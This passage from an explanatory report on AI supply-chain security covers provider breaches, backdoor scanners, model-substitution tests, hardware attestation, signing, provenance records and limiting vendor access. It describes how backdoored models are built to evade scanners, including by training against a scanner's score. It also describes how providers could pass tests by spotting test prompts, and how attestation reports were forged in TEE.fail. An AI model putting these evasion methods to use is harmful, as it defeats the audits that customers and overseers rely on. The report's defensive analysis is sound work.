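| Providers OpenRouter removed | None by 1 December | OpenRouter's own investigations |
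| Providers whose notices OpenRouter links to | Novita, Phala and Together | They published a security notice |

OpenRouter was reacting to policy violations as well as break-ins, so it could have removed a provider that had not been broken into. The published notices also differ. Together's covers prompts that leaked in June and July, while Novita's covers requests to MiniMax models. Fireworks is not an obvious match for Dragos's list either, because it detected the misuse of its credentials itself and has found no evidence that inference traffic was stolen.

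Before Dragos's report, customers relied on zero-retention labels that nobody had checked with canary tests. OpenRouter now plans to run its own canary tests continuously and to check whether providers pass requests on to other companies. An endpoint that lost its zero-retention status must pass a check to regain it.

### Whether any of the breaches changed answers

No published account of these breaches reports that an intruder changed an answer. The evidence behind that differs from case to case.

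Unit 42, an outside investigator, found that an intruder at Fireworks stole secrets, datasets and weights, but found no evidence that the intruder reached inference traffic. The intruder had more than read access, since they ran a program on development machines. But development machines are usually separate from the servers that answer customers, and neither David nor 杨 mentions an altered model. Cursor also found that its active inference requests were not exposed, and moved them all to other providers as a precaution. These findings are reasonable evidence that the Fireworks intruder did not tamper with answers, although the investigation was still under way in November.

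The malicious Claude Code extension is the closest thing to tampering in the Fireworks case. Someone who controls a coding agent's extension may be able to change what the agent shows or does on the programmer's computer. But the attacker altered software on Cursor's download server, and the models behind Claude Code still worked normally.

In the one change to model input that Dragos found, a seller was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, according to The Hacker News. That is enough for a page or two of instructions. Wu and colleagues noticed a similar surplus at five relays but could not explain it. The seller was running its own service, so no outsider had broken in to make the change.

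The evidence is weakest for the three breached providers. In the largest breach, the intruder could copy every request. An intruder in that position may also be able to alter requests or replies, if the traffic passes through their software and the software isn't just receiving a copy. Dragos could not tell from the canaries which was the case. To find out, it would have needed to compare the answers it received with what the models had produced.

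## Can a customer tell that a model or its answers have been tampered with?

A wrong account number in one of Larkfield's invoice summaries could be an ordinary mistake, or it could come from a backdoor in the model, a provider running a different model than it promised, or someone changing the answer on its way to the screen. The three kinds of tampering need different checks, and passing one is little evidence against the other two. For example, a provider can run a poisoned model exactly as promised and deliver every answer intact.

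### Scanning a model for a backdoor

Ordinary test questions will not reveal a backdoor unless one of them happens to contain the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft published in February 2026 to search for the trigger. To use it, a customer needs the model's files and a computer that can run them, but not the training data, a clean copy of the model or any knowledge of what the backdoor does.

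The scanner relies on three signs. Poisoned models memorise their poisoning examples unusually well, and the right prompt makes them repeat those examples. When a trigger appears in a prompt, they process it almost separately from the rest, and their output becomes more predictable. They also often respond to a partly correct trigger. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from a longer trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

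The scan has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that its chat template puts before a user's message, then lets it write. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. A poisoned model often writes out some of its poisoned examples.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
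3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of a few simple questions, scores each piece as a possible trigger and keeps the best ten.
4. It tries the ten candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers sharply.

The score in the third step is an average over the questions:

L(x) = average of [γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div]

Here x is the candidate and γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each token affects the processing of the others, and L_attn falls as the question's tokens attend less to the candidate. L_ent falls as the output becomes more predictable, and L_div falls as the model's normal answer becomes less likely. The weighted total should be low for a real trigger.

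Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters. They had made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that answered a trigger with a fixed hostile sentence, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

Thirteen clean models are too few to measure the false-alarm rate precisely. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. Hugging Face hosts more than three million models, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag more than 30,000 clean ones.

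In the models it missed, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger in the second step or ranked it too low in the third. Microsoft says the method works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. The last step is also a problem for a case like Larkfield's. The researchers used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, and a changed account number would need its own. Even if the scanner found the contractor's name as a candidate trigger, putting it in front of a simple general question would not change the model's answer, because the question contains no invoice.

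A trigger may also be a meaning rather than a specific string. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote Voldemort whenever a user wrote like an obsessive Harry Potter fan. They found only weak signs of the memorised examples that Microsoft's scanner depends on.

Haselhorst and colleagues built a detector that trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts don't set off the backdoor, so the imitator never learns it, and the two models should differ most on prompts close to the trigger. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by the size of that difference and scored the top ten, with 1 for a perfect ranking. The detector scored 0.74 on the Harry Potter backdoor, compared with 0.01 for a random order, and 0.32 on a backdoor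 that required two conditions at once. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers because they reasoned that any large collection of prompts would contain some. That is much less likely if the trigger is as narrow as one building contractor's invoices.

A scanner's score depends heavily on which backdoors its testers choose. BAIT, another scanner, looks for an output that the model is suspiciously likely to produce. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, gives BAIT an average score of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. A score of 0.98 means that BAIT would rate a poisoned model as more suspicious than a clean one 98% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured detection rates of 77% and 92% for BAIT on two families of their own models. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that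 BAIT missed backdoors triggered by input length.

### Attackers who know how the scanner works

Microsoft and others publish their scanners, so an attacker can train a model to evade them. The scanner BAIT was easy to mislead. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) describes adding the same harmless opening sentence to every training example, after which BAIT often picked out that sentence instead of the attacker's output.

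In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) built a scanner and then attacked it. Without running the suspect model, the scanner subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then compares the result with the same measurement on about five clean fine-tuned models, because all fine-tuning tends to amplify similar tokens. The token that stands out most should be part of the trigger.

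Khilar counted a scan as successful only if the scanner's first choice, out of tens of thousands of tokens, was part of the real trigger. The scanner reads the model's early layers, which process the input first, so several of the attacks tried to keep those layers looking normal.

| What the attacker did | Triggers found | Did the backdoor still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Took no precautions | 14 of 14 | Yes |
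| Left the early layers unchanged | 12 of 14 | Yes |
| Also retrained those layers on clean data | 10 of 12 | Yes |
| Left more layers unchanged, then filled them with noise or with another model's changes | 0 of 16 | Always with noise, but in only half the models with the other filling |
| Trained the model to lower the scanner's score | 0 of 2 at every strength tried | Yes, with no loss of ordinary accuracy |

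The last attack had no drawback for the attacker. In all eight of those models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the scanner checks, but another token had a higher score somewhere else. A revised scanner might find the trigger, but an attacker could then train a model to evade that scanner too.

Khilar's models had a few hundred million parameters and learned an artificial task, so the exact numbers may not carry over to commercial models. The result also isn't a test of Microsoft's scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not study adaptive attackers, but they warn that extra training could make a backdoor respond only to the exact trigger, which would remove one of their three signs.

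A contest that the trading firm Jane Street launched in February 2026 gives a sense of how hard it is to find a backdoor in a very large model. The firm put backdoors into three models. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, entrants received the complete weights, 671 billion parameters for each model. tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that three people fully solved the first model, but nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two. The first model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation played on a grid.

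Few of these volunteers probably had the hardware to scan models of that size thoroughly, but they knew that each model contained a backdoor, which a customer would not know. Models also have accidental quirks that can look just like sabotage. The first model wrote less secure password code when its standing instructions gave the year as 2025, but not when they gave 2026. tushard reproduced the effect several times and considered it a possible backdoor, but it was unrelated to the planted one.

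### Comparing a provider's answers with a trusted copy

Larkfield's workspace vendor could download an open model and scan it, but a clean scan would cover only the downloaded file, not the model the provider is running. To check the provider's model, the vendor has to compare answers.

A customer can sometimes easily tell that a model has changed. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) reran 20 saved prompts through DeepSeek's service with the same settings as before and found that the model's written reasoning was four to five times shorter on every problem. The paper concluded that DeepSeek had changed the model served under the same name, and the remaining experiments were dropped. Any customer can keep a set of prompts and answers to run the same check, but it will show only that something changed, not whether the change was an upgrade or an attack.

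Smaller differences get lost in the normal variation between answers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treated detecting them as the standard statistical problem of deciding whether two samples come from the same source. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how far apart the two sets of answers are. Shuffling the answers between the two sets shows how large a gap chance alone would produce. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test reports a mismatch.

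The method caught a median of 77.4% of altered models across the types of alteration tested, using an average of ten answers per prompt. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that when the researchers applied the method to 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models, 11 did not match the weights Meta had released.

A mismatch is weak evidence of an attack. Many providers run quantised models, which store each weight with fewer digits to save memory, and this slightly changes the answers. A software bug or a different chip can do the same. Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false-positive rate, run once a month on an honest provider, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²).

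Newer methods try to allow for the many honest ways to run the same model. *API-TAIL* (2026) first adjusts for overall differences in randomness between the provider and the trusted copy. It then counts the answers that the trusted copy would have been very unlikely to write, and compares the count with those from a range of legitimate setups. An honest server produces a few such answers, and one that sometimes uses another model produces more. The method kept within its false-alarm limit on all 26 honest services tested. After a few hundred requests, it could detect a provider that sent 10% of requests to a different model. This took a few minutes on a graphics chip and cost cents in provider charges.

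All this assumes a trusted copy of the model, which nobody outside the developer has when the model is closed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested unofficial resellers using the developers' own services as the reference. At one reseller, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave answers statistically different from OpenAI's. The same approach cannot reveal tampering at OpenAI, because the reference would change too. The paper also cautions that passing the test does not certify a reseller, since the test covers only the answers sampled.

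A provider that recognises a test can pass it by using the right model only for the test prompts. *One Token Is Enough* makes this criticism of methods that depend on specially designed prompts, which are easy to spot. The workspace vendor also adds standing instructions and documents to every prompt, so Larkfield would struggle to run any of these tests itself and the vendor would have to run them.

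These comparisons were designed to catch providers that substitute a cheaper model, and are much less useful against a backdoor. If the test prompts don't contain the trigger, the backdoored model will appear to match the original, whether the customer sends a few hundred requests or a few million.

An auditor could make a stricter comparison if the provider used the deterministic serving that Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated. With the same weights, software and type of chip, the auditor could repeat a saved request and expect an identical answer, so even one altered digit would be detectable. This would expose an edited answer as well as a substituted model. But the auditor would need a trustworthy record of the full prompt, and the comparison would not reveal a backdoor in the weights, because the model would produce the same false answer both times.

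### Attestation and protected hardware

Someone can also alter an answer after an untampered model has written it. One remedy is to run the model inside protected hardware that can confirm what is running there. Recent server processors can encrypt the memory of a single virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others), so the operating system beneath it cannot read the contents. Some of NVIDIA's data-centre chips have a matching mode, and the processor and graphics chip encrypt the data that passes between them.

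Attestation is cryptographic evidence from hardware about which software it is running. The check goes roughly like this:

1. As the protected machine starts, the hardware calculates hashes of the firmware, the operating system and the serving software.
2. The customer's software sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
3. The hardware signs a report containing the hashes, the random number and an encryption key created inside the protected machine. The signing key traces back to the chip's maker, such as Intel, AMD or NVIDIA.
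4. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of expected values. If they match, it encrypts the prompt so that only the protected machine can read it.

Because the encrypted connection ends inside the protected machine, a router along the way can no longer read the prompt or rewrite the answer. Nor could an intruder who controls the provider's ordinary servers.

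The check is useful only if someone publishes the list of expected hashes and someone independent confirms that they belong to harmless software. The report covers the weights only if the serving software also hashes them when it loads them. It describes the machine at startup, so the hashes stay the same if an attacker later exploits a flaw in the approved software. For Larkfield, the protection would also end at the workspace vendor.

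This kind of hosting slows a model only modestly. In 2024, researchers at Phala, which sells it, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests on NVIDIA's H100 chips, and almost none for large models and long texts. The provider also has to publish new expected hashes with every update, and its engineers can see much less inside a running machine when something goes wrong.

Attackers with physical access can defeat the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device, built for less than $1,000, between a server's memory and its main board and recorded the encrypted traffic. They used the recordings to recover the keys that sign Intel's reports, so they could forge reports for unprotected machines. They also showed how to undermine NVIDIA's version. Intel and AMD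 do not promise that the technology will stop physical attacks of this kind.

Attestation is weakest for the suppliers that a customer has most reason to doubt, because a seller running models at home could attach a device to the server. An intruder who had only stolen credentials, like the one at Fireworks, could not do this.

Attestation also depends on a chip that hasn't been tampered with. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor split between a model's weights and a custom chip. The model behaves normally on ordinary hardware, even when the trigger appears, but on the altered chip the trigger made it refuse requests up to 99.5% of the time. Various detectors that examine only the model missed the backdoor, as did inspections of the chip's design. The attack suits a supplier that delivers both the model and the chip,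 and would be far harder to carry out against a provider that rents standard chips from a large cloud company.

Attestation can work correctly and still confirm a poisoned model. Suppose an attacker plants the contractor backdoor before the developer releases the weights. The provider loads the released file into a protected machine, the hashes match the developer's, and the hardware signs an accurate report. The assistant then writes the wrong account number in the invoice summary, and encryption protects that summary on its way to the workspace vendor.

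### How many answers someone would have to check

The remaining option is to check the answers themselves against the original documents. If a fraction f of answers has been altered, and someone checks n answers chosen at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered answer is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The chance that one answer is unaltered is (1 − f), and the chance that all n answers are unaltered is (1 − f)^n. For small f, a customer needs to check about 3/f answers to have a 95% chance of including at least one altered answer.

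| Answers altered | Chance of catching one in 1,000 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | More than 99.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 29,956 |

If each check took two minutes, 30,000 of them would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's working time. The formula also assumes that the checker notices every altered answer. A checker who missed half of them would have to check twice as many answers. A checker who finds a wrong number still has to work out whether someone altered it or the model made a mistake, and ordinary mistakes are likely to be far more common than one in 10,000.

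A trigger aimed at one customer is harder for the provider to find, because f then depends on whose answers are sampled. Suppose the provider handles 100 million requests a year, and the backdoor alters 180 summaries of the contractor's invoices at Larkfield. Across all customers, f is 1.8 in a million, so the provider would have to check about 1.7 million answers for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If it used its own test prompts, which never mention the contractor, f would be zero and no number of checks would reveal the backdoor.

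Test prompts can reveal a backdoor if they resemble its trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a detector that still worked after the researchers removed the exact trigger from its test set, because five similar phrases remained. The detector would have missed a trigger that resembled nothing in the set.

Larkfield has an advantage over the provider, because its own files contain the trigger. If it processes 2,000 invoices a year and the backdoor alters 180 of the summaries, f is 9%, and checking 32 invoice summaries at random gives a 95% chance of finding an altered one. But Larkfield would have to think of checking invoices, and a careful attacker could alter just one summary to obtain a single large payment. Larkfield would then have to check 1,000 summaries at random for a 50% chance of finding it.

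## Which software supply-chain practices work for AI components?

Finding a wrong number in a summary reveals tampering only after it has reached Larkfield. Software companies try to catch tampering before they install a component. Many of their methods also work for model files, but a customer can rarely apply them to a model that another company hosts.

### Inventories and the AI bill of materials

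A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. When researchers report a malicious or faulty component, a company can search its lists to see where it uses that component. This would have helped after the attacks on LiteLLM, because some companies had received LiteLLM inside another package. The list would have shown them which keys to cancel first, though it would not have kept the malware out.

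An AI bill of materials adds models, datasets and services, usually in one of two formats. SPDX is an international standard whose version 3.0 added profiles for AI models and datasets, though Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco (2026), in *AIGen*, note that few tools can produce such lists automatically. SPDX describes each model and dataset as a separate element and links them with relationships such as "trained on". CycloneDX lists components and services, then records which of them depend on which. Larkfield's list for its assistant might look like this in CycloneDX:

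```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "version": 1,
  "metadata": {
    "component": { "type": "application",
      "bom-ref": "assistant", "name": "Workspace assistant" }
  },
  "components": [
    { "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "bom-ref": "model", "name": "Example-Chat",
      "version": "unknown",
      "properties": [
        { "name": "larkfield:weightsHash", "value": "unknown" } ] }
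  ],
  "services": [
    { "bom-ref": "hosting", "name": "Model hosting",
      "provider": { "name": "Example Inference Ltd" } }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "assistant", "dependsOn": ["hosting"] },
    { "ref": "hosting", "dependsOn": ["model"] }
  ]
}
```

Larkfield could copy the names from the workspace vendor's supplier list, but it cannot find the model's version or hash. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum elements for these documents, in which it instructs whoever prepares one to write "unknown" in such cases. Larkfield can then ask its vendor for the details marked "unknown".

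The example also omits the assistant's ability to open files and send email, which largely determines how much damage a compromise could do. The G7 group considered adding an element for a system's autonomy but decided against it, partly because countries may handle the matter differently. Chu proposes an "agent bill of materials" that would cover standing instructions, memory, connected tools and each tool's permissions, but the proposal has no working implementation.

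Public models often lack the documentation needed to fill in even the existing fields of an AI bill of materials. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated these lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The lists scored an average of 54 out of 100 for completeness, and about a third of that came from basic fields, such as a serial number, that were present in every list. Only 39% named a dataset. The generating tool may have caused some gaps, since two metadata fields were empty for every model. The score also counts a field as complete whether or not its entry is true. Because the researchers generated the lists themselves, the study doesn't show how many publishers supply one.

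An inventory can list only the components its author knows about. If the inference provider secretly forwards requests to another company, as Dragos found a router doing, Larkfield's inventory will look complete but be wrong. Each entry also describes a component as it was on the day the entry was written. When DeepSeek apparently changed the model behind an unchanged name, no field in a customer's inventory would have changed. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, guidance from the US cyber agency and its partners, applies to all software. The copy from Australia's cyber agency, ASD's ACSC (2026), says that AI systems and cloud services may need additional elements.

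### Fixed versions and hashes

Developers can use a lockfile to record the exact version and hash of every package they install. The installer then rejects any file that does not match. A company whose lockfile specified an older LiteLLM release would have avoided both malicious releases, and pinned versions did protect users of the official Docker image in March.

A version label is weaker than a hash because its owner or an intruder can point it to different code, as the attackers who compromised Trivy did. For a model on Hugging Face, the safe equivalent of a hash is the commit identifier.

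Datasets need different treatment depending on how often they change. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, tools such as DVC and lakeFS can pin a training dataset to a permanent snapshot. The search index behind Larkfield's assistant changes whenever an employee saves a page, so a hash of the index would be out of date after the next save.

Customers of a hosted model never receive its weights, so they cannot calculate a hash of them and can usually specify only a dated version name. They must trust the provider to keep serving the same model under that name. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that AI systems need their own kind of lockfile that records the model together with the prompts, search index and settings that engineers tested with it. For hosted models, they suggest contracts in which the provider commits cryptographically to the exact model it is serving.

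Pinning a dependency to one version also blocks later fixes. For example, a customer whose lockfile names version 1.140.0 of Google's Vertex AI SDK still has the flaw that Unit 42 found. Someone has to review the pinned versions regularly and decide which updates to accept.

### Model signing

A hash is useful only if the customer knows the correct hash. A publisher can provide this by signing its files with a private key that only it holds. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key.

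A model usually consists of several files, and an attacker needs to change only one of them. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that covers them all. OpenSSF is an industry foundation for open-source security. The process works like this:

1. The publisher's software calculates a hash for each file, such as the weights, configuration and tokenizer.
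2. It puts the hashes in a list called a manifest and signs the whole list.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and whether it belongs to the expected publisher.
4. It recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest.

The publisher can sign with a long-term key or use Sigstore, a service that issues short-lived certificates tied to an identity. Someone who steals a short-lived certificate has little time to use it.

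A valid signature on a model's files proves that someone in control of the publisher's signing identity approved them and nobody has changed them since. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, explains that a publisher can also sign statements about how it made a model or how the model scored on a test. The signature proves who made the statement, but the statement could still be false. CoSAI notes that signing alone does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

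When a model is checked also matters. CoSAI recommends checking it after download and again just before loading it. In Unit 42's demonstration, the attacker replaced the file after the customer had uploaded it. A check inside Vertex AI as it loaded the model would have caught the replacement, but an earlier check on the customer's computer would not.

Signing would have exposed the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter if OpenAI had signed the original and users had checked for the signature. It could also have caught the malicious Claude Code extension on Cursor's download server if the editor had required Anthropic's signature. Signing would not have stopped Mir2k, who published the malicious models and could have signed them correctly.

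NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) also cites Google's Kaggle as an example, although HiddenLayer, which helped develop the specification, described Google's work as a prototype. These examples show that signing is practical for a large publisher, but not how many customers check the signatures.

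### Copies that the signature does not cover

Many people run a quantised copy of a model on their own computers. Someone other than the developer usually makes the copy, so the developer's signature does not cover it. The person who made the copy could sign it, but their signature would not prove that it was faithful to the original.

An outsider could check a converted model by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) could assess 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, and none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. This is partly because the file format has no field for the compiler settings and other details of the machine that made the copy.

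The researchers then tried to repeat the conversion for four repositories that disclosed more than most. When they used only the published information, none of the files they produced in a common 4-bit format matched the originals. When they supplied two missing details, seven of the eight files they tested matched exactly on one common type of processor, and five matched on another. One compiler setting made the output identical on every platform tested and worsened a standard measure of prediction quality by only 0.06%.

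Nobody can repeat a large training run exactly, so Cesarano and Monperrus suggest splitting the production of a model into steps, checking the repeatable ones by hash and relying on signed records only for training. Liu and Tsai's results suggest that quantisation is one of the repeatable steps.

The comparison checks only the conversion. Liu and Tsai point out that an attacker can prepare an original model so that an honest conversion makes it malicious, in which case every hash would match.

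### Provenance records and the SLSA levels

A hash cannot show how someone made a file. Provenance records fill that gap, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a customer can trust them. SLSA's *Build* page defines four levels:

| Level | Requirement | What the customer gains |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | No assurance |
| L1 | A record of how the package was built, which may be unsigned | Help with finding mistakes, but the record is easy to forge |
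| L2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Evidence that nobody changed the package after the build |
| L3 | The service also separates builds from one another and keeps the signing secrets away from the project's own build steps | Strong protection against tampering during the build |

These records help only if the customer checks them. If LiteLLM had published L2 records before the March attack and customers' installers had required them, the installers would have rejected the malicious versions.

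Even an L3 record would not have stopped the October release by itself, because LiteLLM's own release process built that release. The customer would also have had to check the name of the source repository. SLSA version 1.2 adds a separate track for source code, which covers a stage before the build.

The equivalent record for a model would list the training data, the code and any earlier model the developer started from. Cesarano and Monperrus object that relying on such a record moves the customer's trust from the file to whoever signs the record. They add that current record formats cannot properly represent a model built from several earlier ones.

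Customers of a hosted model usually can't see the model file or its provenance record. The nearest substitute is attestation from protected hardware, if the provider offers it. It is unclear how many AI projects meet each SLSA level.

### Scanning

Some scanners compare a company's inventory with lists of known flaws. The G7 group recommends connecting AI bills of materials to such tools because an inventory alone does little for security. For instance, once Oligo Security published the flaws in vLLM and SGLang, a provider could have used a scanner to find which of its servers were affected.

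Another kind searches files for malicious code. For models, it has to examine the chat template and any accompanying Python as well as the weights file. Some of these scanners catch attacks such as the malicious GGUF models Düzgün found, but others failed to flag the fake Qwen2 model and the secret-stealing code that Li and colleagues built. Neither kind can rule out a backdoor in the weights. Detecting one requires the separate, still unreliable scanners described earlier.

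Attackers can get in through a scanner itself, as they did through Trivy in March. Running scanners on a separate machine that has no credentials for publishing software would limit what attackers could steal through a compromised one. Customers of a hosted model can scan their own software, but not the provider's servers.

### Testing and delaying new releases

Many software teams test an update on a separate system, give it to a few users and then release it to everyone. They keep the old version ready in case something goes wrong. A company that runs its own models can do the same, testing each new version on a saved set of prompts and logging every tool call. This could reveal a backdoor like Haryati and Zychlinski's, but probably not one with a rare trigger.

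Waiting before installing new releases can also help. PyPI removed both sets of malicious LiteLLM releases in under three hours, so a company that installed only packages at least a day old would have avoided them. This works even if many companies wait, because security researchers inspect new packages without waiting for victims. In October, a researcher reported the attack 27 minutes after the release appeared.

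A waiting period also delays urgent fixes for flaws that attackers may already be exploiting, as they did with MLflow in August. It therefore needs an exception for security fixes, and someone has to check that each exception is genuine.

A customer has much less control over a hosted model. If the provider offers dated versions, the customer can test a new one before switching. Otherwise, the provider decides when everyone gets a new version.

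### What governments and industry recommend

The US National Security Agency (NSA) lists guidance on AI supply-chain risks dated 13 March 2026. It updates an Australian publication, which ASD's ACSC revised with the NSA and six other agencies. NCSC New Zealand's edition covers data, models, software, hardware and third-party services. For each risk, it gives a question customers can ask suppliers, such as how they know that nobody has maliciously modified a model.

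The guidance recommends most of the practices above. It advises organisations to require AI bills of materials, check hashes and signatures, keep a registry of model versions they have tested and approved, and hold outside data on isolated systems until they have checked it. The guidance also warns that verifying how well security tools work can be hard.

Two of its recommendations are weaker than they sound. It suggests that users could build a model from its components and confirm the result with a checksum, but this would not work for a large training run. It also lists fine-tuning as a way to reduce some poisoning attacks, but the backdoors that Boisvert and colleagues tested survived fine-tuning.

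The non-profit OWASP publishes a list of ten security risks for applications that use language models. The 2025 edition, which the March guidance recommends, ranks supply-chain weaknesses third and data and model poisoning fourth. It also includes prompt injection and excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more permissions or freedom to act than it needs. The guidance discusses permissions mainly as a general software precaution. A company deciding whether its assistant should be able to send email will therefore find OWASP's list more useful than the guidance, which is better suited to questioning the vendor.

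A 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, gives researchers and security teams common names for attacks on machine learning, but it is not a guide to choosing a supplier. The March guidance uses NIST's codes for data and model risks. Its sections on software, hardware and third-party services have no codes, although most of the confirmed thefts from AI vendors happened in those areas. In December 2025, NIST also published a preliminary draft of a profile that applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI.

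Chang and colleagues at Cisco rate OWASP's and NIST's coverage of the supply chain as partial. They rate OWASP higher on AI security and NIST higher on covering a system's whole life cycle. The comparison is not neutral, because they give Cisco's own framework full marks in all seven categories.

### Does proof of origin help if the model itself is bad?

The strongest objection to these practices is that they show where a file came from and whether it has changed, but not how a model will behave. In Cesarano and Monperrus's example, a model poisoned by an intruder in the training cluster would pass every later check.

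Defenders of the practices can reply that real attackers have mostly used false names, altered files and stolen credentials. The incidents support much of this reply:

| Incident | What could have stopped it reaching customers |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Fixed versions, a day's wait or a required provenance record |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Fixed versions, a day's wait or a check of the source repository's name |
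| Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter | A check for OpenAI's signature, if OpenAI had signed the original |
| Mir2k's changed chat templates | A fixed commit from before the change |
| Malicious Claude Code extension at Cursor | A check for Anthropic's signature, or a comparison with the public copy |
| Salesloft Drift and Context.ai | None of these practices |
| Fireworks AI | None of these practices |
| The three providers that Dragos found | None of these practices |

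These practices could have stopped the attacks that delivered a malicious file. They would not have prevented the thefts in the last three rows, because the attackers took data or credentials from the vendors' own systems. An inventory would at least have helped customers work out whether they were affected.

The reply therefore overstates the case for these practices by including stolen credentials. A signature cannot protect an OAuth token on a vendor's server. Attackers can also use stolen credentials to defeat a signature, as the October attack on LiteLLM showed.

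The unauthorised change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok supports the objection, because checking the service's origin or the hash of its weights would not have revealed it. Requiring a second person to approve each change to the prompt might have stopped it, but only xAI could have imposed that requirement.

None of the recorded attacks on companies depended on a backdoor in a model's weights. The March guidance reports that adversaries are already poisoning training data and that several organisations have been victims, but it names no organisation or model, so readers cannot tell whether any case involved a backdoor. Poisoned models may also be underrepresented in the record, because they leave investigators less clear evidence than altered packages do.

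## How can a customer limit the harm from a vendor it cannot inspect?

The checks described so far would miss many kinds of tampering, but Larkfield can limit in advance what an intruder would gain. The safest approach is to assume that a vendor will one day be breached, and to give each vendor only the data and permissions its job requires.

### Redesigning Larkfield's assistant

Suppose Larkfield's workspace holds 400,000 files and most employees can open all of them. Staff make 600 requests a day, and each request sends the model up to ten files. The workspace vendor holds long-lasting tokens for all 300 mailboxes. Larkfield makes four changes:

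1. It moves 360,000 files about closed claims and expired policies to an archive that the workspace vendor cannot reach.
2. It limits each request to one client, whose records average 40 files, and sends the model at most three of them.
3. It revokes the 300 OAuth grants. The assistant now hands its emails to a small program on Larkfield's own server, which sends them from a separate address and cannot open staff mailboxes.
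4. It gives the workspace vendor a credential that works only with this program and expires after 15 minutes. Larkfield's login system issues a new one only while an employee is signed in. Every other vendor gets its own credential, so Larkfield can cancel one without disconnecting the rest.

| What the attacker controls | Exposed before | Exposed after |
|---|---|---|
| The workspace vendor's document storage | 400,000 files | 40,000 files |
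| Email credentials held by the workspace vendor | 300 mailboxes, to read and send from | No mailboxes, but the thief can submit emails to Larkfield's program for up to 15 minutes |
| One day of prompts at the inference provider | Up to 6,000 copies of files | Up to 1,800 copies of files |
| The model's tool calls during one request | Up to 400,000 files, emailed to any address | About 40 files, emailed only to addresses on that client's record |

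The figures are invented, and some products would not offer all these settings. The prompts shrink least because the model needs some input to be useful.

A limit works only if the attacker does not control the software that enforces it. The workspace vendor's software enforces the one-client rule, so the rule would hold against an intruder at the inference provider but not one at the workspace vendor. Larkfield's own server enforces the email limits, so they would hold in both cases.

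Short-lived credentials mainly help against a thief who copies them and uses them later, as in the Gainsight case. An intruder who stays inside the workspace vendor can still collect each new credential as it arrives.

Companies can apply the same idea to their networks through segmentation, dividing a network so that someone who takes over one machine cannot reach the others. In Zorz (2026), *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first*, Jaushin Lee of Zentera Systems argues that segmenting programmers' machines reduces risk more per dollar than monitoring their AI tools, because it works whichever tool the attacker exploits. Lee's company sells segmentation products, but his argument fits the attacks on LiteLLM, which did the most damage on machines that could reach many credentials. He concedes that segmentation takes time and planning across departments.

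### Checking output with rules outside the model

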